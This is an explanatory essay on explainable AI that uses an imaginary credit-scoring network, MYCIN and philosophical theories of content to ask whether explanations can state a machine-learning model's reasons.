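# Explainable AI and the attribution of content and reasons to machine-learning models

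## What is being asked when a model's decision is explained

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to make the outputs or inner workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples instead of from steps written by a programmer, so even its builders often cannot tell why it gave one answer and not another. An XAI method may produce a ranking of the inputs that mattered most, a heat map laid over a photograph, a sentence in English, or a statement of what would have had to be different for the answer to change. People use these explanations to look for errors, to defend decisions to customers and regulators, and to judge how much to trust a system. How much the explanations establish is disputed, partly because the word "why" covers several questions.

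An imaginary case from *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) helps to distinguish them. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. She fills in her financial history, hands over her social media passwords, and is refused within minutes. No human takes part in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, on a scale from 1 to 1000, and another part of the bank's system uses the score to reject her application.

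Lucie first asks what the 550 means. The bank can tell her that it is a credit score, that it represents how creditworthy she is, and that hers is very poor. She then asks what makes the number mean that, since the same three digits could be a room number. Finally, she asks which considerations led to the score, and whether they included her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter.

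### From a file to a score

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step many times. The input here is Lucie's file, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including how many Twitter followers she has and how many commercial posts she has "liked". A typical unit, or "neuron", multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. Suppose a unit receives the number of late payments with a weight of −4 and the number of years in the current job with a weight of 2. For a customer with two late payments and three years in the job, the total is −8 + 6 = −2, and the unit passes on 0. With one late payment, the total is −4 + 6 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. These results, called the unit's activations, become inputs to the next layer. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128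 units, with roughly 150,000 weighted connections between them, and its final output is a single number.

A training procedure set the network's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The programmers had a database of millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. They ran a case through the network, measured how far its output was from the assessor's score, let the procedure adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

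The bank shows Lucie all of it, and none of it helps her. Nothing in the weights marks the output as a credit score. If the same network had been trained on other data, it could have guessed people's politics or their favourite films, and it would still have consisted of layers and weights. So she cannot learn from a diagram of the network what the 550 means, or what makes it mean that. The training history looks more likely to answer the second question, because it at least connects the outputs with assessments of credit, but Lucie would still need some account of why that connection is enough. For the third question, she points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank first answers that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole yields an assessment. When she presses further,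 the bank can show her where her income sits in the input list, but it can say little about how the later layers weigh it.

The bank is not hiding anything. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could work out the score for any file. But Lucie lacks a description of the calculation in terms of incomes and payments, and a justification for thinking it is the right one.

Nor is the trouble with computer code in general. Cappelen and Dever set SmartCredit beside a few lines of code that test whether a number is prime. Given 5009, the program tries every whole number from 2 to 5008 as a divisor, finds none that works, and prints that 5009 is prime. Having no such divisor is what being prime consists in, so a reader can see from the code why the output means what it does. (Even this takes for granted that a certain symbol in the code stands for division, as they admit in a footnote.)

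### When the designers wrote the content in

For some decades, much of AI was closer to the prime-number program than to SmartCredit. MYCIN, a 1970s medical system that gave advice on bacterial infections, used if–then rules that its builders had collected from physicians. Rule 9, for example, concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if a standard dye test is negative and the organism is round. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself. MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks, so that the program could print any rule as a sentence. It also kept a "history tree" that recorded each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded.

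A doctor using MYCIN could interrupt the consultation by typing WHY. In one session, MYCIN had asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired. When the doctor typed WHY, it replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed three facts already established, then printed Rule 37, which would draw a conclusion from those facts if the patient had caught the infection outside the hospital. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN explained that the category would help identify the organism. The command HOW showed how a fact had been established. MYCIN responded with the rule it had used or, for the result of the dye test, with "You said so".

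The great merit of these answers was that they showed the rule the program had used. But they couldn't justify that rule, because the system didn't contain the reasons for its rules. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN answered WHY by finding the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal about which that rule drew a conclusion. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, which people dislike, but a doctor who asked MYCIN would have learned only that the rule existed. MYCIN also tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the rules' numbering was often the only reason it asked one question before another.

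Mycin's rules were about teeth and bacteria because doctors and programmers had written them to be. Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. No one wrote SmartCredit's middle layers to be about anything in particular.

### The rise of XAI

Work on explaining neural networks goes back at least to the 1990s, but it became an organised field, called XAI, after 2016. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early symbolic systems could print a trace of their inferences, but they cost too much to build and failed on messy real cases. The learned models that replaced them performed better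 but were harder to explain.

DARPA's programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that the agency defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The evaluation plan accordingly measured whether users formed a correct picture of the system, did their tasks better, trusted the system appropriately and were satisfied with its explanations, although a false explanation can also satisfy a user.

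The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the regulation's "right to explanation" made XAI a matter of legal compliance as well as research.

The methods fall into several families. Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original, either on all inputs or only on files close to Lucie's. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output, such as $200 more income. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. Intervention changes an input or an internal state to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Verbal methods produce a sentence, which may come from a second model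 or, with language models, from the model under study.

Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model is trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. DARPA wanted both, but expected readable models to be less accurate, since the most accurate methods tended to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional, which shows the expected relationship rather than measured results.

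Afroogh and colleagues complain that readable models then became an afterthought, and they argue against using a second model to explain a black box post hoc. If the second model matched the first completely, they argue, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. The second must therefore differ from the first, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This conclusion seems hasty, because an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still contain nothing false. "With $200 more income you would have passed" may be true, even though it is a tiny part of what there is to know about SmartCredit. The argument does count against a surrogate offered as a full account of how the network works.

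### Content, faithfulness and reasons

The content of a state or output is what it is about and how it represents that thing. The content of the 550, for example, is that Lucie's creditworthiness is poor. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content, such as the lit pixels on the bank's screen or a number in memory. One sign that something has content is that it can be true or false. Cappelen and Dever compare a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with a sock, which can be worn through but cannot be false. If the 550 has content, it may be wrong about Lucie, but it is much less clear whether the 13,483 in the middle of the network could be wrong about her.

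An explanation is faithful if it agrees with how the model produces its output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision explained by "employment stability", which the model does not use. This explanation is unfaithful even if a customer finds it convincing or it is good financial advice.

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason, and the distinction matters a good deal for Lucie. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent based the decision. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the decision came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the three with Othello, who kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened. Nothing favoured the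 killing, so there was no normative reason for it. Othello's motivating reason was the supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason was the fact that he believed it had happened.

Motivating, explanatory and normative reasons can differ in a lending decision. Suppose a clerical mix-up puts another customer's file under Lucie's name, and a human loan officer turns her down because the file shows a default on a car loan. The supposed default is the officer's motivating reason. The officer's false belief that she defaulted and the mix-up behind it are both explanatory reasons, but neither gives the bank a normative reason to refuse her. If her income is too low to cover the repayments, that is a normative reason to refuse her, even though the officer never looked at it.

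Some writers use "explanatory reason" only for facts about an agent, such as the officer's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a much broader use, on which anything that features in the explanation of anything qualifies. The broad use suits networks because it requires no agent, but it also makes explanatory reasons easy to find. On this use, the multiplications that the bank showed Lucie are a complete explanatory reason for her 550, though she was right to find them unhelpful.

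"Why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, as Martens and colleagues point out, but people often confuse them in practice, even data scientists with experience of causal inference. The first is about the model and the second is about Lucie's finances, which a model that relies on accurate proxies may not explain at all. An explanation that answers one question can easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

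### Four claims about one late payment

Suppose Lucie once paid a card bill two weeks late, and the bank tells her that SmartCredit "took the late payment into account". That phrase could mean four things, each a stronger claim about the model's internals than the one before it.

| Claim | What it asserts about the late payment | What bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Without it, the score would have been different | Deleting the entry and running the file again |
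| Information | From some internal state one can tell, better than by guessing, whether a customer has paid late | Training a probe on the activations |
| Representation | Some internal state is about late payment, and can be right or wrong about it | A theory of content, together with the state's history and use |
| Reason | SmartCredit lowered the score in the light of the late payment | All of the above, and the part that the representation played in producing the score |

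Say the bank deletes the entry, runs the file again and gets 610. The score depends on the late payment, at least given the rest of Lucie's file. It does not follow that a given state further down the network carries information about late payments. Imagine a unit that outputs 1 if exactly one of two things is true of a customer, a late payment or a preference for paper statements, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose that one customer in ten has paid late, and that half of all customers take paper statements, whatever their payment record. Then among the customers for whom the unit outputs 1, one in ten has paid late, and among those for whom it outputs 0 the share is also one in ten. The unit alone reveals nothing about late payment. Yet deleting Lucie's late payment flips it, and can move her score. (The information is still there in the input, and a probe that had access to both this unit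 and the entry for paper statements could recover it.)

Conversely, a layer may carry information about late payments that no later layer uses, so a probe succeeds even though deleting the entry changes nothing. A successful probe is therefore no evidence of dependence, and establishing one of the four claims does not guarantee the ones before it.

A unit can also carry information about something without representing it. People who pay late often run an overdraft at the end of the month, so a probe can guess late payments quite well from a unit that responds only to overdrafts. The unit carries information about late payment roughly as smoke carries information about fire. Representation differs from this kind of correlation because it can be wrong. A unit that represents late payment misrepresents a customer who has an overdraft but has always paid on time, whereas if the unit merely correlates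 with late payment, that customer is an exception to a statistical pattern and there is no error.

Cappelen and Dever make a similar point with StopSignDetector, an imaginary network whose light is supposed to blink at photographs of stop signs. Training ensures only that the network responds to some property, S, that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S may be something no human could grasp. A change too small for the eye to notice can remove S from a photograph of a stop sign, so that the light fails to blink. Engineers call this a misclassification, but that assumes the network was about stop signs, and if it was about S, it made no mistake.

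The step from representation to reason can fail in a more indirect way. Suppose that some state of SmartCredit correctly represents Lucie's late payment, and that the network takes in only the latest 200 entries on an account. The late payment led to a penalty fee, which added an entry and pushed out her annual bonus, until then the oldest entry in range. Her score fell because the bonus was missing. If the late payment and its fee were removed, the bonus would be back in range and the score would rise. So the output depends on the late payment, and an internal state carries information about it and represents it, but her lateness never counted against her. A letter from the bank that gave "late payment" as the reason would be wrong, even though the score did depend on the late payment.

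The late payment can be SmartCredit's motivating reason only if it enters the process as something that counts against lending to Lucie, and it is an open question whether anything in a network can do that. Cappelen and Dever hold that "without content, there are no reasons", because a reason must itself have content and must support a claim. They concede that this simplifies a live dispute, since some philosophers take normative reasons to be plain facts, which represent nothing. They also think that a network's states get their content largely from outside the network, from its history and social surroundings. If they are right on both counts, Lucie's third question cannot be answered before her second.

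## Theories of content and what could fix what a model represents

Lucie's second question was what makes the 550 an assessment of her credit. Philosophers call a theory that answers this kind of question a metasemantics. The choice of theory affects where XAI researchers should look for a model's reasons, and Cappelen and Dever think that most of them have looked in the wrong place. Their argument has four steps:

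1. To explain a decision by reasons, one needs a claim that the system made and something that supports the claim. Both must have content.
2. Relations to things outside a system, such as its history and the people who use it, fix its content.
3. People have explained and justified their decisions for a very long time without knowing anything about the computations in their brains.
4. So explanation by reasons does not need such knowledge, and studying a network's internal computations will never lead to its reasons.

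The second step is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a man who has picked up the name "Feynman" and knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, but the man still refers to Richard Feynman when he uses the name, because a chain of speakers connects him with the parents who gave it to their baby. Nothing in his head singles Feynman out, so even a perfect brain scan would not reveal whom he means. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its atoms, molecules or threads, when that value depends on what people do with banknotes.

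No one names things for SmartCredit, and it has no intention of using words as others do, so Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's account by letting training take the place of naming. Suppose programmers labelled each old file "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring rule rewarded the network for agreeing with the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this anchored the network's output to the property of being high risk.

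They admit that the details are unsettled. Suppose Pat, a programmer, labels past defaulters "high risk" but mistakenly gives the same label to A, B and C, who repaid their loans. It is unclear whether the network is then anchored to being high risk, or to being high risk or one of A, B and C. The scoring rule also matters. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk customer a 1% chance of being high risk. The Brier score, a common rule that adds up squared errors, gives a penalty of 1.96, while a logarithmic rule gives a penalty of 2. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty would be less than 2% higher, but the logarithmic penalty would be half as high again, at 3. The logarithmic rule thus pushes a network harder to avoid confident mistakes. If SmartCredit makes most of its confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators, one rule might anchor it to "high risk" and the other to "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

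Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by asking which would give the system's users more knowledge. That depends partly on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators at all. It seems to follow that the bank could change what SmartCredit's output means by changing its lending policy, without changing the model's weights. This is strange, though perhaps no stranger than a banknote losing its value without physically changing. A bigger limitation is that the theory covers only the output. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have shown at most how SmartCredit could say that Lucie is high risk, and nothing about any reasoning behind it.

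### From "unnecessary" to "irrelevant"

The history of human explanation shows that knowledge of internal computations is unnecessary for finding reasons, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is irrelevant. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes, yet genes affect the colour of a calf. Cappelen and Dever nevertheless find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that knowledge of internal computations is irrelevant, and they predict that research into a network's internals is bound to fail as a way to find reasons.

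Human explanation also relies on a shared language and a similar way of life, which Lucie doesn't have with SmartCredit. When a loan officer tells her "you paid late", she can assume that the officer has beliefs about late payments and means roughly what she does by "late". She can't assume this about SmartCredit, because it is unclear whether any of its states are about late payments.

Cappelen and Dever's externalism leaves room for internal evidence. In a parenthesis, they allow that a person's internal state "may do some of the work in fixing content", and deny only that it does all of it. The banknote is also a poor example for them, because although a note's history makes it genuine, a shopkeeper checks for that history by holding the note up to the light and looking for the thread.

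One of their footnotes makes the difficulty worse. Training usually has a random element, so two networks trained on the same data can sort new cases differently, and the properties they respond to may differ greatly. Suppose two banks train copies of SmartCredit on the same files and use them in the same way. If external relations alone fix content, both copies' outputs about Lucie have the same content. But one copy might rate her lower because of her late payments and the other because of the French film fans she follows. To find out, someone has to study the networks themselves, or at least test them on altered files.

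This is the usual motive for mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many different algorithms can perform the same task, so a model's success does not reveal which one it uses. They cite the philosopher Alex Grzankowski among those who contrast the study of "inner" workings with the study of behaviour, but they think the contrast is misleading, because odd behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown are good clues to a mechanism. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) points out that neuroscientists have faced many of the same criticisms and have developed methods for dealing with them.

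In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to describe a system's mechanisms in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition, for example that it is hot outside. He challenges the field to achieve "thought logging" by building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. For SmartCredit, an entry might read "Lucie paid a bill late, 90% confident". Researchers more often report that a network has a "feature" for something, such as late payment. But "late payment" by itself is neither true nor false and is not a claim about anyone, so a log of features could not give the reasons for SmartCredit's decision about Lucie. Chalmers does not think that inspection can replace a theory of content. The methods he assesses include philosophical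 ones based on psychosemantics, the theory of how mental states get their content, and anyone who writes a log needs some such theory to know what to record.

### Late payment or overdraft?

Suppose researchers find a unit in SmartCredit that is active for all 100 of the bank's customers who run an overdraft at the end of the month, and for no other customers. Eighty of the 100 have also paid a bill late. The unit might represent overdrafts and be right every time, or it might represent late payment and be wrong about 20 people. The main theories of content differ on what determines which of these it represents.

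On causal and informational theories, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it carries information about. The evidence is statistical, and here it favours the overdraft, which predicts the unit's activity perfectly. But one can always find a description that fits perfectly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs usually trigger, but that a horse triggers one night in bad light. This looks like a mistake, but if the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about dogs or horses in bad light, and there was no mistake. Any error can be redescribed as correct in this way. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise distinguishes representation from information, which is always true, on the grounds that a representation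 can be false.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the more everyday example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for things on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry as much information about location as before. Correlation also leaves open how far back along the causal chain the content lies. SmartCredit's unit correlates equally with Lucie's overdraft and with the number in her file that records it.

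Teleosemantic theories, developed by philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, base the standard of correctness on function. A heart that stops beating has failed, because hearts evolved to pump blood. Likewise, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it gets this wrong. In SmartCredit's case, the evidence would come from its training. If the human assessors marked customers down for paying late but not for overdrafts, the training procedure kept the unit because it helped to pick out late payers, and its responses to the 20 punctual customers are errors. Researchers could check this by finding old files that contained only an overdraft or only a late payment, and working out how the unit's response to each affected the network's error. If the two always went together in training, however, the history gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

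Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard objection to teleosemantic theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living man. The copy behaves exactly like the original but has no evolutionary or personal past, so on a strict teleosemantic view its states are about nothing. A random list of numbers that happened to match SmartCredit's weights would raise the same problem, since it would give every customer the same score as SmartCredit without having been trained. Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he learns from success and failure. Shea's version of the theory suits neural networks better than older versions because it allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution.

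A third family of theories appeals to structure. A map represents a town because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. On this view, researchers would look at how customers are arranged in the space of activations, where each customer is a point and similar patterns of activity lie close together. Suppose customers who paid one, two and six weeks late fall along a line in that order, with proportionate gaps, regardless of the size of their overdrafts. The model then more plausibly represents late payment than overdraft size. But many things can be put in order with similar gaps, so a match in structure rarely determines which of them the model represents.

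Landau and Keren make this objection to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". This 2024 proposal holds that large models increasingly organise data in similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. Its evidence is that when one model treats two inputs as similar, other models tend to do so too. Landau and Keren reply that this can show a shared structure without showing what the structure is about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for larger models having more chance matches, though some local ones remained.

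Lastly, a state's content may come from its causal role, that is, from what produces it and how the rest of the system uses it. The natural way to test this is to intervene on the state. Suppose SmartCredit also predicts when a customer's next payment will arrive and how much the customer will pay in overdraft fees, and researchers activate the unit artificially. If the predicted payment date moves later and the predicted fees stay the same, the rest of the network uses the unit as an indicator of late payment. But if the unit only lowers the credit score, its role is consistent with representing late payment, overdrafts or many other signs of credit risk.

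The theories can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that overdrafts switch the unit on, that training kept it because it helped to find late payers, and that it only ever lowers the score. Then the unit is about overdrafts on an informational theory and about late payment on a teleosemantic theory, while on a causal-role theory its content may be no more specific than "bad sign". Further measurement of SmartCredit would not settle which theory is right. This seems to me the main obstacle to reading reasons off a network, because even someone with complete access to its workings and history would still have to choose between philosophical theories.

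### What the stop-sign detector detects

The same problem arises for the output of StopSignDetector, the imaginary network whose light came to respond to some property S of its training photographs. S could be the property of being a photograph of a stop sign, but it could also be any of countless others. Many of these are complicated relations among pixel values and may have no name.

If someone slightly alters an image of a stop sign, S can disappear and the light can stay off. Engineers call such images adversarial. The changes can be visible, and Cappelen and Dever mention a few bits of coloured tape on the object and a small change in the angle of the photograph.

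Cappelen and Dever argue that training gives engineers no good reason to expect S and stop signs to occur together in new photographs, because a correlation is reliable only if some causal structure supports it, and the only known causal connection here runs from S to the light. This conclusion is too strong. If the engineers hold back 10,000 photographs from the same car cameras and the light is correct for 9,900 of them, they have ordinary inductive evidence about the next photograph from those cameras, whether or not anyone can say what S is. The same result is poor evidence about photographs that somebody has chosen or altered to fool the network.

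Adversarial images don't settle what the light means either. On an informational theory, the light was always about S, so staying off was correct. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, the engineers' labels anchored the light to stop signs, so the tape causes an error. Externalism therefore supports engineers who speak of "misclassification". But it won't help them predict the next misclassification, because for that they need to know about S, which depends on the network's computations.

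### Outputs as evidence only

Perhaps the engineers could do without content. Cappelen and Dever consider a "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view, on which the blinking light is evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. The light has no content, and people form their own beliefs when they see it. A bank could similarly treat the 550 as a number that tends to go with default.

The evidence view improves on another way of avoiding content. Alfred, a fictional AI developer in Cappelen and Dever's discussion, suggests that a program's words mean what its programmer intends. SkinVision is an app that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is malignant. If a mischievous programmer made it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of a high chance of malignancy, Alfred's suggestion would imply that SkinVision had become very bad legal software. The evidence view avoids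 this problem because the output still correlates with malignant moles, whatever words the programmer attaches to it.

Cappelen and Dever reply first that the view assumes the light is reliable evidence of stop signs, which S puts in doubt. The 10,000 photographs suggest that this doubt is easy to exaggerate. They also conjecture that any theory of reliability that could deal with S would come close to being a theory of content. They may be right about errors, since one can't say which blinks are failures without saying what the light is for. But a bank can use the score of 550 without settling that question. It needs to know how often customers with similar scores have defaulted.

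The drawback of this view is that it rules out explaining the score by the model's reasons. The score can still depend on Lucie's late payment, and an internal state can still carry information about it, but no state represents it and SmartCredit has no reasons. The bank would have to give its own reason, which is that it believes Lucie is high risk and takes the score as evidence. Lucie could then ask how good that evidence is and for which customers it fails, but not what reasons SmartCredit had for her score.

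### Harding's three conditions

Researchers who want to claim more than this need a test for representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed one in 2023, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate it. A state represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the property.
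- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state could misrepresent the property.

The unit that is active for 100 customers meets the information condition for both late payment and overdrafts. If switching it off changes credit scores, it also passes a simple test of use, but this doesn't show which information the network is using. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argued that iterative null space projection fails to separate the hypothesised content from a confounding one. This method removes from a network's activations whatever a simple classifier could use to predict a property. In SmartCredit, removing the traces of late payment would also remove much of the trace of overdrafts, so a change in the scores could be due to either.

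Two other works question the condition on misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for identifying beliefs in language models, and relies instead on standards of accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. This may be fair as a point about testing, but some standard of error is still needed to distinguish the content "late payment" from "late payment or overdraft".

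The same work criticizes Harding's conditions for making representation relative to a task, which limits what researchers can say about what a state represents in general. This hardly matters for SmartCredit, which has one task. It is a real drawback for a language model that may use the same state to write a poem and to check a contract, since a finding about one task would not apply to the other.

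### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues make the idea of use more precise with a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a complicated system carries out a simple algorithm. Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. Two diamonds and two smiling faces, for example, call for a yes. An obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and checks whether the results agree.

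They describe a small network that implements this algorithm. It receives four numbers, one for each object. In the first layer, one unit subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Both units output 0 if the first two objects are the same, and one outputs a positive number if they differ. Together these units make the algorithm's first comparison, and two more units do the same for the last two objects.

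An intervention can test whether the match is more than a correlation. Give the network two matched pairs, so that the right answer is yes. Then force the units for the last two objects to take the values they would have had if those objects had differed. The network's answer changes to no. The algorithm's answer changes in the same way if someone overwrites its second comparison with "different". Geiger and colleagues require this agreement for every permitted intervention *i*:

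τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*ω(i)*)

Here L is the low-level system (the network) and H is the high-level algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the correspondingly altered algorithm.

If the match holds, the units for the last two objects represent whether those objects are the same. Geiger and colleagues reach this conclusion by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content. Cappelen and Dever's externalism could explain where that content comes from, so internal and external evidence can complement each other. On this combined view, the bank's records establish which entry in Lucie's file concerns late payments, training ties the output to credit risk, and the causal structure in between can then give content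 to states that nobody labelled.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. Geiger and colleagues report that when researchers trained a network on the matching task, they could not find the algorithm's steps in any groups of individual units. The steps appeared only after the researchers rotated the space of activations, which means treating weighted mixtures of units as the variables. This is a modest change, but more liberal translations can attribute to a network steps that no part of it performs. For example, one part of a circuit might compare the first two objects while another computes the final answer directly from all four. No part compares the last two, but the result of that comparison follows from the first comparison and the final answer, so a liberal enough translation will "find" it in the circuit. Geiger and colleagues doubt that every such translation should count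 and warn that lax rules may lead to too many claims of representation.

Their account also faces Fodor's problem. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. Intuitively, the network has misrepresented that pair, but a second algorithm with an exception for the pair matches the network perfectly, and by that algorithm there was no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the first algorithm because it is simpler, which may make it better at predicting new cases, and because a larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. The appeal to a larger system is a partial return to externalism, because it makes the difference between a mistake and an exception depend on something outside the network.

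### Contents without human words

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask what would happen if a system's contents, unlike late payments, overdrafts and stop signs, were things that people have no words for. Suppose that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. It might instead cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that people would struggle to know what sort of thing it was. This could happen even if the system's output were in English, since it could use English words to express contents of its own.

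Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of coping with alien content. The first, bridging, is finding a human content that is close enough to the alien one or overlaps with it. They compare this to the relation between "ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it. The two don't mean the same, but someone who mistook one for the other would get by. The second, integration, is adopting the alien content as one's own. People could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. If the word merely abbreviated that description, it would be useless, because it would teach them nothing new. To share the system's content, they would have to stand in the right relation to the system, and which relation is right depends on what gives the system's states their content.

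Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien contents are possible, but their earlier theory suggests where to expect them. If human labels anchor a network's outputs, a network trained on human labels has outputs with familiar contents, however strange its computations are. Alien contents are more likely in its middle layers, which nobody labelled, and in systems trained to find patterns without being given any categories. Researchers hope to find reasons in those middle layers. Cappelen and Dever complain that most work on explainable AI takes human-type contents for granted. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim put the problem more bluntly in the title of their 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

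That title is too pessimistic if a rough translation is good enough, which depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a state in SmartCredit lowers the scores of 1,000 customers, 900 of whom have paid late, and no human term fits it better than "late payment". An auditor who wants to know which customers the state affects can use that phrase, as long as the explanation also mentions the 100 exceptions. Lucie wants to know what to change. If the state responds to something that merely tends to accompany late payment, she may pay every bill on time for a year without changing her score.

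## Whether an explanation can state a model's reasons

Even if the bank can show that some state of SmartCredit represents Lucie's late payment, it still has to show that the late payment was SmartCredit's reason for the low score. With a human loan officer this step is usually easy, because Lucie can take the officer's word for it unless she suspects a lie. Some philosophers think an explanation of a network can take much the same form as the officer's statement and serve much the same purpose. Others think this form is misleading, because a network has no reasons to report.

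### Treating a network as an agent

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that explanations of neural networks should be judged by the same standard as explanations of human decisions, at least when people want them in order to assess whether a decision was justified. People accept a loan officer's explanation, for example, even though it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli holds that in many such cases an explanation is good enough if it meets two conditions. First, it should explain the system's output by beliefs and desires, or something close to them, as in "the system believes that late payers tend to default, and it aims to predict defaults". Second, it should track the system's behaviour, meaning that someone who knows the explanation can predict the system's outputs much better than by guessing. The explanation can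 be incomplete, and it need not match the steps by which the network computes its answer.

The philosophical basis for this is Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do: applying the laws of physics to it, relying on what its parts are designed to do, or treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. His favourite example is a chess computer. Calculating the flow of electrons through it or tracing its millions of lines of code would be hopelessly slow. But someone who assumes that the computer knows the rules and the positions of the pieces, and wants to win, can rank the 20 or 30 available moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top four. On Dennett's theory, if treating a thing as a rational agent predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives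 do, one can say that it has those beliefs and desires.

Zerilli applies the theory to a network that scores prisoners who are up for parole. Its "beliefs" are the facts in the prisoner's file and the generalisations it learned in training, for instance that a prisoner over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Anyone who knows a few such rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7 will get a low score. The network's desires are less interesting, since all it "wants" is to assign risk scores. Zerilli admits this but thinks desires still help to predict behaviour. Knowing what a parole officer believes about reoffending isn't enough to predict what the officer will do, because the officer may be corrupt and want to free a friend.

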